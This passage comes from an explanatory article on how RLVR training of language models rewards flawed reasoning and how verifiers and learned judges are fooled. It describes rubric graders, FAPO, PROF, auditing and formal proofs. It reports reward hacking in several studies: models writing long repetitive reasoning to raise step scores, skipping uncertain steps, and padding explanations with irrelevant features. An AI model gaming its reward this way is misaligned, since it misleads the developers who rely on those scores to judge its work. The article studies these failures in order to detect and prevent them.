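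Ray also tested math-verify, an existing open-source answer checker. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten contained the right value but didn't mark a final answer, so a more lenient developer might count some of them as right. A stricter checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60. Both checkers accepted all 40 correct responses. But the SymPy checker could read only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for math-verify, and it might well reject correct answers in formats that Ray didn't include.

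Fuzzing runs on an ordinary computer, but it finds only the kinds of fault that someone thought to try. It also can't help with flawed reasoning that ends in a right answer, because even a faultless answer check would reward it. Ray trained only simple search procedures that chose among fixed templates, not a language model.

### Scoring solutions against a rubric

To penalise a correct answer reached by luck, the reward must depend on the working. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each training problem, listing what any sound solution must do. A rubric might require the solution to check that a divisor isn't zero, or to prove a pattern instead of extending it from a few cases. Gemini then scored sample solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubrics, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict those scores.

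They used this small grader to train Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems, and trained a second copy on the same problems with the ordinary answer check. On AIME 2024, they gave each model 1,024 attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt reached the right answer through reasoning that Gemini judged sound. The rubric reward raised this score from 26.7% to 62.6%. The ordinary pass@1024, which ignores the reasoning, also rose, from about 58% to 84%.

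The mix of flaws changed too. The table counts flawed solutions with right answers for four of the six types.

| Type of flaw | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 |

Errors that don't affect the answer became more common, which Mang and colleagues attribute to the rubric-trained model writing longer solutions, with more chances for error. If so, accepting more harmless slips for fewer miracle steps is a good trade, because only miracle steps are unsound by definition.

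The grader is far from reliable, since 17.6% of the correct answers it scored a perfect 10 had flawed reasoning. Gemini both supplied the grader's training scores and judged the results, though a human check found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model. The researchers did not test Gemini as a direct scorer without rubrics because they considered the test too expensive, so the benefit may come from Gemini's ability rather than from the rubrics.

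### Penalising flawed right answers

Ding and colleagues keep the answer check and add a detector for flawed reasoning. Their method, flawed-aware policy optimization (FAPO), gives a correct answer a reward of 1 if the reasoning is sound and 0 if it is flawed, and gives a wrong answer −1. GRPO then compares the rollouts in each group as usual. The table shows the resulting advantages for two groups of eight rollouts.

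| Group | Sound | Flawed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

FAPO still encourages flawed solutions while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, then discourages the flawed ones once sound solutions are in the majority. This lets a weak model keep learning from flawed solutions early in training, a benefit that was lost when they received the same fixed penalty as wrong answers.

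The detector is a 4-billion-parameter model trained on labels from Qwen3-32B. On right answers with known flaws, 87.5% of its flags were correct, and it flagged 91.4% of the flawed solutions. Both figures are slightly better than Qwen3-32B's. The next table compares Qwen2.5-32B after ordinary training and after FAPO. GPQA-Diamond is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share, ordinary | Flawed share, FAPO |
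|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

Multiplying accuracy by the share of right answers that are sound gives the share of all answers that are both right and sound. On AIME 2024, this share rose from about 33% to 39%, nearly twice the gain in accuracy. The score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, also rose from 28.6% to 33.6%, although all the training problems were mathematical.

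FAPO improved soundness much less on GPQA-Diamond, where over two fifths of correct answers still had flawed reasoning. A model can often rule out options or guess on multiple-choice questions like these, and the penalty was never applied to them in training. Qwen3-32B both labelled the detector's training data and measured the share of flawed answers, which makes the measurements less reliable. Small human checks also found an improvement, with 2 flawed solutions in 20 on AIME 2024 with FAPO and 4 in 20 without it.

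The detector added less than 20% to the training time. The strength of the penalty also needs tuning. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.1 when trained with the ordinary reward, 36.8 with FAPO's default penalty, and 39.6 with a harsher one. Under the harsher penalty, a correct answer with flawed reasoning earns −1/3 by the paper's formula.

### Using the judge only to choose examples

Ye and colleagues use the judge only to select which rollouts to train on. In their method, the process consistency filter (PROF), the answer check alone determines the reward. The model generates more rollouts than training will use, and the judge, a process reward model trained to score individual steps, rates each one. PROF keeps the right answers whose steps score highest. Of the wrong answers, it keeps either a random selection or those with the lowest-scoring steps. It also keeps the numbers of right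 and wrong answers as close to equal as it can.

In a test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions before training, the filter discarded the lower-scoring half of the right answers, which removed 65.88% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would remove about 50%, so using the judge's scores removed roughly 16 percentage points more. The filter therefore reduced the share of right answers that were flawed from 26.28% to about 18%.

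The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. The blended-reward column shows a comparison in which Ye and colleagues added the judge's average step score to the answer reward.

| Model | Answer reward | Blended reward | PROF, wrong answers chosen at random | PROF, wrong answers chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
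| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

PROF's gains are modest, and one version did worse than the answer reward on Llama. Its effect on soundness was also modest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 6% of right answers on test problems after PROF, compared with 8% after ordinary GRPO. When the researchers restarted solutions from intermediate steps, PROF's steps led to right answers more often on all five benchmarks, by 9 to 37 percentage points.

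PROF's extra rollouts and step scores take compute, but with similar total compute it still gained almost 2 points more than GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model. PROF also works with a less capable process reward model, and still averaged about 51% when that model had 1.5 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

### When the judge becomes the target

In every row of that table, the blended reward did worse than the answer check alone, although it used the same judge as PROF. It favored a high average step score, and the model learned to raise the average by writing long, repetitive reasoning. Its responses grew uncontrollably long, and the variety of its outputs collapsed.

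Ding and colleagues saw a similar failure when they tried to discourage unexplained jumps by rewarding the share of steps that came before the first error. The model began to write down only high-confidence steps and skip the uncertain ones, which left unexplained jumps in its reasoning. This raised the share without improving the reasoning, and progress stalled after an early gain.

A model has many more ways to change the score from a judge of reasoning than from an answer-matching program, because the judge's score depends on thousands of words. Broader checks usually rely more on such a judge.

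*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) shows the danger in a small experiment without any training. The task is to find a short program, built from six operations such as doubling and squaring, that reproduces a hidden program's outputs. A program's true score is the share of eight test inputs it gets right. The learned judge never runs the program. It predicts the score from the program's length, which operations it contains and which follow one another, based on 1,000 scored examples per task. Reddy and Karmakar sampled N candidate programs and kept the one with the highest predicted score.

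With one candidate, the average true score was 0.08. As the number of candidates grew, the true score of the judge's choice rose, peaked near 512 candidates, and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while the judge's rating kept rising. When the researchers ran all 2,048 candidates and picked the best, the score reached 0.83.

The true score need not fall. Reddy and Karmakar prove that if the judge's rating and the true score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, selecting by the judge gains ρ times as much as selecting by the true score. Selecting by a judge with a correlation of 0.5 would then give half the gain at every N and never lower the true score. The true score falls only if the judge's errors concentrate among the candidates it rates highest. In a larger set of about ten billion possible programs, the true score didn't fall but levelled off at about a third of what running the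 programs achieved.

### A richer reward that did damage

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested partly wrong rewards on a task where a program can compute the true quality of an explanation. Access rules allow or block an action according to ten features, such as the user's role, and the model must explain a decision by naming the features that caused it. The rules cover 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to check them all and find exactly which features matter.

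Suppose three features determine a decision. Naming only those three earns the full true score. Naming five irrelevant features as well keeps recall at 1 but lowers precision to 3/8, and the true score, which combines the two, falls to 0.55. One of the imperfect rewards checked only sufficiency, or whether the named features are enough to determine the decision, so adding irrelevant features never lowers it.

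Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each reward, starting from a true score of 0.731.

| Training reward | Final score on that reward | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Recall only | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.940 | 0.667 |

With the sufficiency reward, the model padded its explanations with irrelevant features, in one case naming eight features when three mattered. The recall reward, which also has no penalty for irrelevant features, led to the same behaviour. The decision-only reward did little harm because the model learned little from it. Nearly every response had the right decision, so all the advantages were zero in 137 of the 150 steps.

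Before training, the researchers measured how often each reward ranked the worse of two explanations higher. The decision-only reward did so 50.4% of the time, no better than chance, and the sufficiency reward 20.8%. Yet training on the sufficiency reward led to the lower true score. The final difference between the two, 0.047, is only about twice the stated uncertainty on the decision-only score, so their order is less certain than the damage relative to the exact reward. That damage appeared in all ten replication runs and exceeded two standard errors in seven, but its size varied a lot.

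The direction of the judge's errors helps explain the result. If the judge overrates something the model can easily do, such as naming more features, training teaches the model to do more of it, whereas rejecting some good explanations wastes them. Similarly, when arithmetic verifiers made systematic errors, accepting wrong answers did more lasting damage than rejecting right ones.

A learned judge is not always harmful. In the same experiments, training with a language model as the judge did about as well as training with the exact reward. Training for 200 steps with the rubric grader as the only reward also improved both accuracy and soundness. Neither run was long by the standards of a large laboratory, and a judge that works for 200 steps might fail over 2,000, because the judge stays fixed while the model keeps training against it. Keeping the exact answer check and using the judge only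 to penalise or filter, as FAPO and PROF do, limits how much a model can gain from a high judge score.

### Auditing a sample of accepted responses

Developers can't identify wrongly accepted responses from the training record alone, so they need new judgments of correctness. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted responses during training and using the resulting labels to correct each update.

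The simplest correction would push down the probability of the errors that the audit found. But correct responses share the model's parameters with the errors, so this can push them down too, as it did at first in one of the researchers' simulations. They therefore remove any part of the correction that would change the pass rate. If g is the direction that raises the pass rate fastest and a is the direction that raises the probability of audited errors fastest, the correction is

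−λ (a − (a · g / ‖g‖²) g)

where λ sets its strength. Accepted responses are either correct or errors, so if the correction leaves the pass rate alone and lowers the probability of errors, correct responses must gain what the errors lose.

On the digit-replacement task, ordinary GRPO left only 2.2% of responses correct. Auditing every accepted response raised this to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

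These results are excellent, but they come from a task where a program can supply the labels. In mathematics, an audit would often mean reading a proof. If training produces 512 rollouts per step for 200 steps and the verifier accepts 60% of them, auditing a quarter of the accepted ones would require about 15,400 labels. At ten minutes per label, an expert would need nearly 2,600 hours. The labels would also contain mistakes, whereas Moya and colleagues' mathematical guarantee assumes correct labels and an audit set that covers every accepted error.

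Audits take fewer resources when they are used to repair the training set before training, starting with the tasks that an audit like Zhang's flags, or to keep a learned judge up to date. Reddy and Karmakar report a GRPO experiment in which training against a fixed judge cut the true reward by 90%. When they regularly retrained the judge on true results for 10% of responses, the true reward ended six times as high as with the fixed judge. This also worked better than updating the judge with labels from a language model, which suggests that the benefit came from the true results and not just from the retraining.

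### Changing the problems

Developers can also widen the check without a judge by altering the problems. The renaming check for the train puzzles is the ideal case because a program can rerun the model's rule on altered trains. In mathematics, a final answer such as 7 can't be rerun, so the model must solve each altered problem from scratch.

An altered problem must make both the memorized answer and the solution template fail, as replacing 2^24 with 4^24 does. Training on such problems would reward the template less often. But someone has to know which condition the template ignores and work out the new answers, which Yao and colleagues had to do by hand for their altered competition problems.

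Programs can generate unlimited fresh problems when they can also compute the answers, as with arithmetic and logic puzzles. This prevents models from recalling specific answers, but if a generator always builds problems the same way, they may cover such a narrow range that one template earns the reward on all of them.

Held-out exams can expose inflated scores before a developer uses them to choose a training method or checkpoint, but they don't change what a model learns. Their main drawback is that they require many new problems. Measuring a score near 50% with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes 0.25/0.02² = 625 problems, which is about 21 years of AIME. An exam also stops being a fresh test once its problems enter training data or developers have used it repeatedly to choose between models.

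### Formal proofs

Formal proof comes closest to checking everything without a learned judge. The model writes its argument in a language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones. The kernel rejects guesses, unjustified steps and generalisations from three cases. Reddy and Karmakar cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that trained on millions of problems translated into Lean and reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

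The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. Suppose a translator turns the 2^24 problem into Lean but omits the condition that n is greater than 1. The answer to the formal problem is then 8, and the kernel will accept a valid proof of it. If the translated conditions contradict each other, the kernel will accept a proof of any conclusion. Lean's conventions can also change a problem's meaning. Subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so a careless translation may turn a false claim into a true one.

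Each formal statement must therefore be checked against the original, and with millions of problems, a language model will probably do the checking. This reintroduces a judge, but a safer one if developers fix the statements before training, because the model being trained can't tailor them to the judge's errors. The model can still learn to exploit existing mistranslations, most easily one that recurs across many problems. If it writes its own translations during training, the judge is again under full optimization pressure.

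The other drawback is limited coverage. Many subjects have no formal language in which to state a question, and Reddy and Karmakar consider it an unsolved problem to translate empirical claims, such as whether a drug target is promising, into formal terms. Even in mathematics, requiring formal proofs may exclude useful ideas that are hard to formalise.

### Checking a claimed gain

Readers can apply these checks to a claimed gain from RLVR in order. The early ones need only the published report, but the later ones may need new tests.

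1. Confirm that the base and trained models had the same number of attempts and that the base model had a prompt and answer format that suit it.
2. On an exam of about 30 problems, look for an average over at least ten runs, not the best run.
3. See whether the gain clearly exceeds what random or format-only rewards produce on the same model, and whether it appears in more than one model family.
4. Compare the gain, not just the final score, on problems newer than the base model and on altered problems where a familiar method fails.
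5. Find out exactly what the training reward accepts, and whether anyone tried wrong answers on the verifier before training.
6. If a learned judge supplied any of the reward, look for a separate measure of quality that kept rising until the end of training.
7. Read a sample of right answers to hard problems, or check who did, and be wary if the judge that shaped the training also graded the result.
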